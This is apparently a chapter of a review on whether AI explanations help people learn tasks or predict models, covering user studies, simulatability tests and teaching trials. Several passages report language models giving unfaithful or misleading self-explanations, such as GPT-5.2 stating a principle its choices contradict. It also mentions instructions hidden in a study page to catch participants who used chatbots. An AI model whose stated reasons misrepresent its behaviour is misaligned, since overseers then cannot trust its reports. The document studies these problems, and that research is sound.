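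The two experiments may disagree because their instructions differed. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their performance. The tasks differed too. A programmer who has AI write the code skips most of the practice, while a student who gets help with an essay can spend the saved time reading. Students with AI did report spending more of their time on reading and searching. The AI model doesn't explain the disagreement, since participants in both experiments had GPT-4o.

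The same kind of user learned in both experiments. Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and they kept an advantage a week later. The 9% who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but that advantage was gone in their unaided essays. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classes both experiments as trials that randomised access to AI but only observed how people used it. To find out whether asking for explanations causes better learning, researchers would have to assign some people to ask for explanations and others to ask for solutions.

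### Carrying an understanding from one AI to another

People who use several AI systems may also apply what they learned from one to the next, which can lead to mistakes if the systems weigh the same information differently. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) designed explanations to prevent these mistakes. People who read them learn primarily how the AI behaves, and only indirectly how to do the task.

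Their explanations approximate an AI's prediction with a weighted sum. For the risk of diabetes, for example, each of a patient's attributes, such as age, is multiplied by a weight, and the results are added up. An explanation for a second AI that predicts heart disease could list a new set of weights to memorise. Wang and colleagues instead show how each weight changes:

new weight = scale × old weight.

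In one example, body mass index counts about the same for both diseases, age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease, and average blood sugar counts 5.1 times less and in the opposite direction. The method keeps as many of these scales as possible at 1, so people have few changes to remember. When the second AI uses different attributes, such as height and weight instead of body mass index, the method provides a grid of numbers for converting one set into the other.

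Wang and colleagues tested changes of prediction with 400 people and changes of attributes with 222, using AIs that predicted either health risks or air pollution. For each case, participants estimated the AI's output with the weights hidden, estimated it again with any explanation their group received, and then saw the answer. When the prediction changed, people who saw how the weights were related made the most accurate estimates for the second AI and were also better at judging afterwards how much each weight had changed. The results were weaker when the attributes changed. For health risks, the conversion grid worked no better for the second AI than a separate list of weights, and some participants in a preliminary study found the grid overwhelming.

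The main analysis of accuracy combined estimates people made with the weights hidden and estimates they made with an explanation in view, so it does not separate learning from assisted performance. The questions about how the weights had changed are better evidence of learning, because people answered them at the end from memory. In the preliminary study, one participant who had no explanation of the second AI reused the weights they had learned for the first, and so mispredicted the second.

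## Explanations of the AI itself: can people predict what it will do next?

In a simulatability test, such as the one Wang and colleagues ran on diabetes risk, the right answer is whatever the AI outputs, even if the AI is wrong. Anyone who supervises an AI benefits from predicting its mistakes. A nurse who can tell that a triage system will wrongly send home young women with chest pain knows which of its decisions to check.

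### Removing the explanations before the test

Researchers call the basic test forward simulation. People first see some inputs with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predict the outputs for new inputs, which gives a baseline. Next they study cases with explanations, then predict again without them. Alternatively, researchers can randomly assign people to two groups, show explanations to only one, and compare the groups' predictions.

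Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed showing people the explanation of the same output they had to predict, but many explanations reveal that output. LIME, a widely used method that approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, also displays a predicted probability for the answer, so people can read the answer from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine an extreme case in which a method encodes only the model's answer. Everyone shown this explanation would get a perfect score without learning anything about how the model works.

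People who know only the task can predict a model's output whenever the model is right. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore chose test cases half of which the model got wrong. They also required people to predict the model's output for every case, because otherwise an explanation that applies to few inputs could look better than it is.

### Movie reviews and incomes

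Hase and Bansal used two models. One judged whether a sentence from a movie review was positive or negative, and the other judged from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the words or attributes that counted most for the output, with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that makes the output very likely.
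- Prototype shows a similar known case and what makes it similar.
- Decision Boundary shows a few edits that would change the output.
- Composite combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Besides forward simulation, they took a counterfactual test. They saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The explanation stayed in view in this test, but it was about the original input, so participants had to work out what it implied for the altered one.

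The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed some other words. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one, which suggested that the output would stay positive, as it did. Participants got five of six answers right after seeing a LIME or Prototype explanation, up from three of six before. Anchor was less helpful for another review that the model had classified as positive. Its rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes a positive output very likely, but the altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied.

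Across 2,166 predictions, only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from about 71%, and Prototype raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 10 points from about 63%. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by splitting the same predictions by dataset and by type of test, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. Colin and colleagues also point out that participants always worked without explanations first and with them second, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

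Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. Composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions. Higher ratings were not reliably associated with correct predictions, though there was too little data to rule out a modest link.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,150 online workers and, after screening, analysed data from 723 of them in three main experiments. Each person took part in only one condition, which removed the practice problem. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. They could consult earlier examples during the tests, because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had struggled to remember what they had studied.

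The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. Colin and colleagues compared six methods of making them. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that highlighted eye-catching regions but had nothing to do with the model, in case having something extra to look at made people try harder. The researchers scored each method with a ratio:

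utility = accuracy after studying explained images ÷ accuracy after studying the same images without explanations.

In one experiment, the model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it told two plant families apart by their leaves, which most people can't do, and leaf shape alone isn't enough to do it. In the last, it confused kit foxes with red foxes. This table shows average accuracy over the three experiments.

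| What the model classified | No explanations | Most useful method | Utility | Methods that helped significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% (Grad-CAM) | 1.34 | 3 of 6 |
| Leaves | 75% | 85% (SmoothGrad) | 1.13 | 3 of 6 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 60% (Saliency) | 1.00 | None |

The best method for one task could be poor for another. Saliency was among the most useful methods for leaves but did not help significantly with huskies.

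Colin and colleagues also checked whether an automated score could have predicted these results. A common way to measure a heatmap's faithfulness is to delete the pixels it marks as most important and see how far the model's confidence falls. Methods that scored higher on this test were no more useful to people, and some of the least useful scored highest. Six methods and three tasks are too few to estimate the relationship precisely, but the result is a good reason not to rank methods by the automated score alone.

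The visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor of failure. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. People can see the difference if it highlights snow in one photo and grass in another, but if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, they still don't know whether the model responded to the ears' length, shape or colour.

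### What a language model's own explanation implies

Language models can put their reasons into words, so a reader can check whether those reasons hold for other questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test on such expectations, which they call counterfactual simulatability. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and infers its answer to a related question. The main score is

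precision = follow-up questions on which the inference matches the model's answer ÷ follow-up questions for which the explanation implies an answer.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80%. To check that the score could detect bad explanations, the researchers made models argue for answers the models had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make it more predictable.

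Precision excludes questions for which the explanation implies no answer, about four in ten of those the researchers generated. The study also had no baseline, so some of the 80% may reflect what readers could have guessed from the model's original answer alone.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added a baseline. If A₀ is accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is accuracy with it, their score is

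(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀).

An explanation that raises prediction accuracy from 80% to 86% closes 6 points of the 20-point gap to perfect accuracy, so it scores 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two attributes. The models' own explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong.

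In one such case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, and a reader could not have predicted that from the stated principle. All the predictors in this study were language models, so the results show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people can use it.

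### Testing people and language models on the same questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a study from January 2026, tested both kinds of predictor. They collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 on the same kind of yes-or-no question that Chen, Zhong and colleagues had used. Some of the follow-up questions came from these three models. Hong and Roth made the others by changing something that affects how people interpret a question in conversation:

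| Change | Original question | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| What the question assumes | Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan? | Would it, if the sea were 4,000 metres higher? |
| A key word | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could it outrun a sports car? |
| A quantity | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| The context | Is this animal a good pet? | Is it, given that it is a large wild tiger? |

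Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. For each one, they had to guess yes or no and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a two-point gain in a study this small could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up added context and by 4 when it changed a key word or an assumption, but it barely changed on follow-ups written by language models.

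Participants' notes suggest why the explanations did not help more. People predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but many explanations did not address the condition that had changed. Others distracted people with a convincing detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched from a right prediction to a wrong one.

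The language models that made predictions seemed to benefit much more. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by about 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But unlike the people, the models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. The next table shows the effect for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and the follow-ups written by Llama-3.3.

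| Predictor | Explanation | Chose to guess | Right when it guessed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 55% | 84% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 88% | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 71% | 85% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 90% | 87% | 78% |

If GPT-3.5 Turbo had guessed on 88% of the questions at its original accuracy of 84%, it would have been right on 74% of all questions. Nearly all of its 30-point gain therefore came from guessing more often. The explanations may have given it good grounds for the extra guesses, but it might also have got many of them right without an explanation if it had been forced to guess, as people were.

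GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions matched people's 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1's agreement with people, averaged over the seven types of follow-up, was about 57% in both cases. Predictions made by coin toss would match half the time. Agreement varied widely by question type. With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions matched people's on 82% of questions that added context but only 30% of those that changed an assumption.

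### Learning the model's rule without learning the task

The husky experiment shows how far understanding a model can differ from understanding its task. Suppose the model calls every animal on snow a wolf and every other animal a husky, and is wrong on half of the test photos. The scores would then be as follows.

| What the person knows | Predicting the model | Naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
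| Only the rule about snow | 100% | 50% |
| Only how huskies and wolves differ | 50% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

A faithful explanation of this model would help people predict its answers very well, but anyone who adopted its rule would become much worse at naming animals. People who already know what a husky looks like can reject the rule and use it only to anticipate the model's mistakes. A novice who studies the leaf model lacks the knowledge to do this. In their own experiments, Chen, Feng and colleagues found that people agreed with a model more often when they were prevented from using their normal intuitions to judge its answers.

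People can pick up a bad rule from an AI even if they know the right one. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, taught people to diagnose an invented disease by checking whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI then gave advice that was always wrong for samples with a 40/60 split between dark and light cells. People who had worked with this AI kept making the same mistake after the advice stopped. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), the same researchers found that warnings reduced the effect, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than people who had always worked alone. The AI gave recommendations without reasons, so the experiments don't show whether an explanation would have made people more likely to adopt the bad rule or helped them see that it was wrong.

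An explanation can teach people something sound about the world and still lead them to mispredict the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It said yes, and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. The reasoning is coherent and informative about Moroccan food. A reader who had learned from it would have predicted that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but when they asked, GPT-4 said it is not.

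Better predictions don't always mean that people have learned how a particular model works. If a model is usually right, anything that teaches the task will also make its answers easier to predict. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with questions about short passages, using a language model as the predictor. Llama-3's own step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning improved predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on whose reasoning it was. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other models that gave the same answer were roughly nine-tenths as useful as a model's own. Models may share habits and mistakes as well as information about the task, so these comparisons can't show that the benefit that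 carries over between models comes from teaching the task correctly.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, a 2021 paper on the design of user studies, notes that few studies measure whether explanations help people predict the true answer instead of the model's. A trial could measure both by randomly assigning people to study cases with or without explanations, then asking them what the model will answer on each new case and what the right answer is. If people who studied explanations of the husky model were better at predicting its answers but worse at giving the right ones than people who studied without explanations, they would have learned the model's rule and mistaken it for a way to recognise wolves.

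## Explanations as lessons: trials in which people study and then work alone

Researchers who follow Michie's criterion turn what a machine has learned into a lesson, then compare people who had the lesson with people who learned only from examples. They don't ask people to predict the machine or take its advice. Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid, Lun Ai and colleagues have published four such trials. In all four, the machine learned by inductive logic programming, which produces a short list of if-then rules. People read the rules themselves in the first trial, text and pictures based on the rules in the next two, and text written by language models in the last.

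### Rules about invented chemistry

In the first trial, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who could read logic programs. The researchers randomly chose 22 of them to work out, from a few examples, which pairs of invented substances counted as "exothermic". Thirteen of the 22 wrote down a rule, and only one got it right. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 on a seven-question test. They then read the rules the machine had learned from the same examples, and averaged 5.24 on a similar test.

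Some of that rise could come from practice, since these students were taking the test for the second time. The remaining 21 students are a fairer comparison because they took the test only once, after doing an unrelated task and reading the rules. They averaged 4.33, which is 2.57 (about 1.15 standard deviations) more than the students who had only examples. These figures leave out the student who found the rule, but including that student would raise the examples-only average to just 2.0.

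The gap may overstate what people learned. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held between two substances, so guessing on those five would give 2.5 right answers on average. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students left questions unanswered instead of guessing. Students may also have been able to see the rules while they answered. In the researchers' previous experiment, the program appeared again beside the first question, and if this test used the same layout, it measured assisted performance. Even then, the result would show that people can apply a rule they couldn't find themselves.

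### Why one explanation helped and another hurt

The disguised noughts-and-crosses trial had 29 people in each group. Explanations helped in two-move positions (p = 0.028), made no detectable difference in one-move positions and did harm in three-move positions (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues explain all three results with a theory they call the cognitive window, which sets one limit on how hard a rule can be to follow and another on how hard it can be to learn.

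The first limit depends on how the effort of following the rule compares with the effort of solving the problem without it. Under the two-move rule, a player makes two pairs while leaving the opponent none. A pair is two pieces in a line that one more piece would complete. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs. A player who doesn't think in pairs has to imagine every reply and check whether a win is still possible.

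Ai and colleagues estimate effort by counting the symbols a person must keep in mind at each step. A nine-square board requires 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board. Imagining a single move takes 34, mainly because the player has to remember the board both before and after the move. Counting pairs avoids many of these imagined moves, so the two-move rule saves effort. The one-move rule is only to make the winning move, which people would do anyway. Under the theory, a rule that saves no effort should bring no benefit.

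The second limit is on how much a person can learn in a short lesson. Ai and colleagues treat learning as a search through all the sets of rules that someone could build from the ideas they have. The number of possible sets is

mⁿp⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ,

where n is the number of rules in the set, m is the number of forms a rule can take, p is the number of basic ideas and j is the largest number of conditions in one rule. In the board game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so the formula becomes 32ⁿ. That gives 1,024 possibilities for two rules, about a million for four and about 34 billion for seven. Online workers' written answers suggested that they could manage about two rules, and university students about four. The full strategy for winning in three moves takes seven. The theory predicts that a lesson beyond the limit will do harm, because people will remember only parts of it.

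In a later paper, Ai and colleagues shorten the theory to a rule of thumb that an explanation hurts when understanding and using it takes more work than solving the problem unaided. This rule doesn't fit the board game. By the researchers' own measure, the three-move strategy took less work to follow than an unaided search, yet it was the one that hurt, because of its length. An explanation can therefore describe an efficient method and still leave people worse off if they can't learn all of it in the time they have.

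The theory matches the results partly because the researchers fitted it to them. They used what participants wrote during the experiment to estimate how many rules people could learn, then used that estimate to explain why the same participants did badly. A better test would estimate this number from one group and use it to predict how another group does on a different task.

The written answers are also weak evidence that explanations helped people understand the two-move strategy. Among online workers, 2 of 37 answers from people who had studied explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from people who hadn't. The difference was larger among university students (9 of 23 answers compared with 1 of 9), but only 13 students took part.

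### The order of the lessons

The fruit-sorting trial tested the order of lessons as well as the explanations. People learned to merge two ordered rows of fruit into one and to sort a jumbled row. Merging helps with sorting because a person can build short ordered rows and then combine them.

Ai and colleagues taught merging first to two groups and sorting first to the other two. In each pair, only one group saw explanations of merging. Three groups had 20 people and one had 19.

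Everyone had the same lessons, but people who learned merging first sorted better on the final test (p = 0.001), by about 0.7 standard deviations based on the test statistic. Merging is the simpler skill, and it may have given people a building block for sorting. But the sorting test always came last, so people who learned sorting first had a merging lesson between their sorting practice and the test. Some of the difference may therefore be due to forgetting, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out such effects.

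The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting. The researchers had predicted no benefit for merging, because following the machine's rule took as much effort as working without it. The result only weakly supports their prediction, because a trial with about 40 people in each group would usually miss a benefit smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Adding an explanation to a worked example has an average benefit of only 0.16 standard deviations.

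Ai and colleagues also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with the steps of known sorting methods. In quick sort, a person picks one fruit, divides the rest into lighter and heavier piles, and repeats this within each pile. In merge sort, they combine short ordered rows into longer ones. In insertion sort, they put one fruit at a time into its place in a growing row. Dictionary sort is the same, except that they start looking for each fruit's place from the middle of the row.

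| First lesson | Explanations of merging | Method that spread | Used it in practice | Used it in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Yes | Quick sort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Merging | No | Merge sort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Sorting | Yes | Dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sorting | No | Insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

The researchers conclude that explanations helped people who learned merging first to adopt an efficient method. In that group, attempts that resembled quick sort scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.73 for other attempts. But the table counts anyone who used a method at least once, and people had eight problems in the test compared with four in practice, which would raise the test numbers even if nobody had changed their approach. As a share of all attempts in that group, quick sort rose only from 17.5% in practice to 23.8% in the test. People also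 chose their own methods, so the higher scores may reflect who used quick sort rather than the method's effect.

### Teaching people to find faults

The fourth trial, from 2025, tested whether language models could write the lessons. The researchers had designed the earlier explanations by hand for each task, which takes an expert's time and is hard to repeat for many subjects.

The lesson taught the circuit-testing strategy, which is to find the one faulty gate keeping a lightbulb from turning on by choosing the test that most evenly divides the gates that could be faulty. To test a circuit, a person connects a power source to a cable partway through it. If the bulb lights up, the fault is before that point; otherwise, it is after.

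Ai and colleagues used three steps to teach people how to search a circuit for faulty gates. People first learned to find the gates that send power to one bulb and nowhere else. They then worked out which gates a test would rule out as faulty and which it would not. Finally, they chose the better of two ways to search the same circuit. Everyone saw visual feedback on their answers in the first two steps. One group learned without written explanations, another read explanations by language models, and the third read short ones by experts. For the final step, the expert's text had 38 words and the language model's had about 320.

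The test had 15 problems. The first five used new circuits. In five others, people looked for a blockage in a network of water pipes by measuring pressure, and in the remaining five they looked for a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three kinds of problem, so the pipe and list problems tested whether people could apply it in a new setting.

For each problem, people chose only the first test to carry out. The researchers scored the choice by how much information the test would give:

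H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of suspects in the smaller of the two groups that the test creates. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. If no even split was possible, the best available test scored 1. This formula gives generous partial credit. Someone who always chose a split of two and six would lose less than a fifth of the marks without having learned to look for the most even one, so a real difference in understanding could produce only a small difference in scores.

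The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long on the problems. To catch people who used AI, they hid instructions in the page that would appear only if someone copied the text into a chatbot. In their preregistered analysis, they found no significant difference between the groups on any subject. They then looked for differences within smaller groups. The table shows how far ahead the people who read the experts' explanations were, in standard deviations.

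| Test problems | p-value, all 144 people | Smaller group examined | Lead over no written explanation | Lead over language models' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 0.32 | Good starters | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| Water pipes | 0.85 | Good starters who read quickly, on harder problems only | 1.26 | 0.93 |
| Ordered list | 0.41 | Good starters who read slowly | 1.35 | 1.31 |

The overall result makes a large benefit from the language models' explanations unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The trial had 40 people without written explanations and 62 who read the language models' text, so it would usually have missed a benefit smaller than about half a standard deviation.

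The results for smaller groups are weak evidence, though they look impressive. Only 56 people counted as good starters, or roughly 16 in each of the two smaller conditions if they were spread evenly. With so few people, a measured lead of 1.08 is compatible with a true lead of anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.8. The researchers also divided people by reading speed and problems by difficulty, and each added division makes them more likely to find a difference by chance. The pattern is also inconsistent, since the experts' text helped slow readers with the list and quick readers with the pipes. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values for the six leads in the table all lie between 0.038 and 0.052, so slightly different groupings could have changed which leads were significant.

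Another problem is that the researchers identified good starters by their performance on the first trial problem, which came after the lesson. The explanations could therefore have affected who counted as a good starter, so the good starters in each condition may have differed in ability even though people were randomly assigned. The number of good starters didn't differ significantly between conditions, which is reassuring but doesn't show that these people were alike.

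The latest version of the paper is more cautious than the first. Its title now says that explanations by language models "Do Not Yet Suffice" for teaching this kind of strategy, and its abstract calls the advantage of the experts' text exploratory.

### Highly rated explanations that taught nothing measurable

Before the trial, Ai and colleagues had three language models rate explanations, collecting more than 6,000 ratings. The models rated explanations from the full pipeline, in which several models interpreted the machine's rules and another summarised their interpretations, above those from a single model asked directly. They also rated the pipeline's explanations above the hand-written templates from the board-game and sorting trials, scoring the templates lower because they were hard to follow and had little educational value.

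People who read the pipeline's explanations of circuits did no better than people who read none, so a high rating did not guarantee learning. But the trial doesn't show that the models would have ranked the lessons in the wrong order. The models compared the pipeline's text with templates about games and sorting, while the trial in effect compared it with experts' text about circuits, which had served as a reference answer for the models' ratings. Nobody tested whether people would learn the board game better from the pipeline's explanation than from the template. To find out how well ratings predict learning, researchers would need ratings and transfer scores for the same set of explanations.

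The ratings also failed to reflect factual mistakes. One explanation told readers to count the gates before and after each test point and choose the point that balances them. This method works if the gates form a single line but can fail if current can flow around the test point. The three models still rated the explanation 8, 6 and 9. Human experts checked the highest-rated quarter of the explanations before the trial, and for one lesson they rejected several that ignored the layout of the circuit.

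Because of these checks, the explanations people read were correct, so errors are unlikely to be why people didn't learn from them. Ai and colleagues think the text gave people too much to take in for such a simple strategy, which fits research on cognitive load. But the experts' text also described what to do directly, while the language models' text used named strategies. A trial that shortened the language models' text without changing its approach could test whether length was the problem. The models dated from early 2025, so the result doesn't show how well newer ones would teach the same lesson.

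### Mathematics explanations from GPT-4

An earlier and much larger experiment did find that a language model's explanations helped people learn. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes this preregistered experiment, in which about 1,200 people practised mathematics problems. According to The Decoder, people either tried each problem first or saw the answer first, and they got no explanation, an ordinary explanation by GPT-4 or one that GPT-4 had tailored to include particular problem-solving strategies. They then took a test of similar problems without help.

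In a second experiment, some people read explanations that contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. Kumar and colleagues report that these people learned less than those who read correct explanations but more than those who saw only the correct answer. A marker who checked only accuracy would therefore rate the correct answer alone above the flawed explanation, even though people learned less from it.

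One possible reason is that an explanation can use the right method but contain an arithmetic mistake. Suppose it divides the price of four tickets by four and multiplies by seven to find the price of seven, but gets the multiplication wrong. A reader can still learn to find the price of one ticket first. An explanation that multiplied the price of four tickets by seven would teach a wrong method and might well do harm. Kumar and colleagues limit their conclusion to "certain types of errors". The test problems were also similar to the practice problems, so the result concerns near transfer.

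The results of the mathematics and circuit experiments may differ because the experiments made different comparisons. An explanation of a mathematics problem usually includes a worked solution, and the comparison group saw only an answer. In the circuit trial, even people without written explanations saw visual feedback and two complete searches for a fault, so the text could help less. The mathematics experiment was also about eight times as large and could detect smaller benefits. Kumar and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in 2025, but it tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, and newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics.

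### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach people something no human had known, whereas the earlier lessons all taught things people could already explain. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The researchers suspected that it used ideas chess players had never described.

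AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as a large set of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched these numbers for patterns that might correspond to chess concepts, without choosing the concepts beforehand. They kept patterns that seemed both new to human chess and teachable.

They then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, chess players of the highest rank. The grandmasters studied prototypes, which are positions that illustrate a concept especially clearly, and then tried new positions that called for the same concepts. All four did better than they had before the lessons, a result Schut and colleagues first reported in a 2023 preprint.

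This is promising evidence that experts can learn from a machine even when nobody can yet put its knowledge into words. But the study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The grandmasters may have got used to the type of problem, or learned to look for moves they would normally dismiss. The later positions may also have suited them better. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved about one time in sixteen.

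Researchers could apply Michie's criterion to chess by having a second group study the same number of AlphaZero's positions, chosen without regard to any concept. If that group improved just as much, the benefit would come from seeing how AlphaZero plays, and the search for concepts would have added nothing. Because few grandmasters are available, researchers could instead teach each player a random half of the concepts and test every player on all the concepts. If players improved more on the concepts they had studied, that would be evidence that the prototypes taught those concepts in particular.

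The prototypes also come without a verbal explanation. Each one shows what to do in one position, and the player has to work out why. Two grandmasters could improve equally after forming different ideas from the same positions, and neither idea would have to match the pattern in AlphaZero's numbers. Researchers could test whether the knowledge can be passed on in words by asking the grandmasters to describe what they had learned, then giving the descriptions to players who hadn't seen the prototypes. Grandmasters have also spent years learning to find patterns in chess positions, so a weaker player given the same prototypes might see only a series of odd moves.

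## How an explanation persuades without being understood

The trials that used explanations as lessons ended with a test, so researchers could check what people had learned. People who read an AI's explanation outside an experiment are rarely tested. They have to judge for themselves whether the answer is right and whether they have understood the reasons, and an explanation can influence both judgements without teaching them anything.

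An explanation persuades when it changes what a reader believes or accepts, whether or not they understand the reasons. Suppose a technician reads that the first check on a 16-joint cable should go between joints 8 and 9 because this "optimises the diagnostic entropy profile". The technician may follow the advice and feel that they know why it works, but still not know where to start on a 24-joint cable.

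### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate how well they understand even familiar objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing it, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

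People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as how to cook pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. Almost everyone can do up a zip, so explaining how one works seems easy until they have to do it. Similarly, someone who can follow every sentence of an explanation of why an AI model refused a loan may assume they know how the model weighs income against debt.

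Some of the drop in ratings may come from a general loss of confidence, not from people discovering a particular gap. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things.

Getting explanations from someone else could make the illusion of understanding worse. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people seem particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when they watch something being explained. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says that people may also believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

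### Lectures that feel better than they teach

Inflated ratings can still help people choose between two explanations, as long as the better one gets the higher rating. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found that the better option does not always get the higher rating. They randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class, where students do much of the work themselves. Both groups had the same content and handouts.

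Students learned more in the active class but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students in the lecture agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed it, that the instructor was effective and that they had learned a great deal. The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same results, with almost 150 students taking part. If the university had chosen a teaching method by these ratings, it would have picked the less effective one.

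Students are rarely confused during a smooth lecture, but working on a problem shows them what they can't do. They may mistake that difficulty for a sign that they aren't learning. A well-written AI explanation could have the same effect as a smooth lecture, especially if readers never try a problem themselves.

Learners don't always misjudge in this direction. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, students felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already had degrees, may be better at judging their own learning. Some readers' ratings may therefore be more trustworthy than others', but researchers need test scores to identify those readers.

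### Empty reasons and jargon

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason, regardless of its content. In a 1978 study, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. The restatements in the Social Security experiment were similarly empty reasons, and they satisfied readers as much as real ones did.

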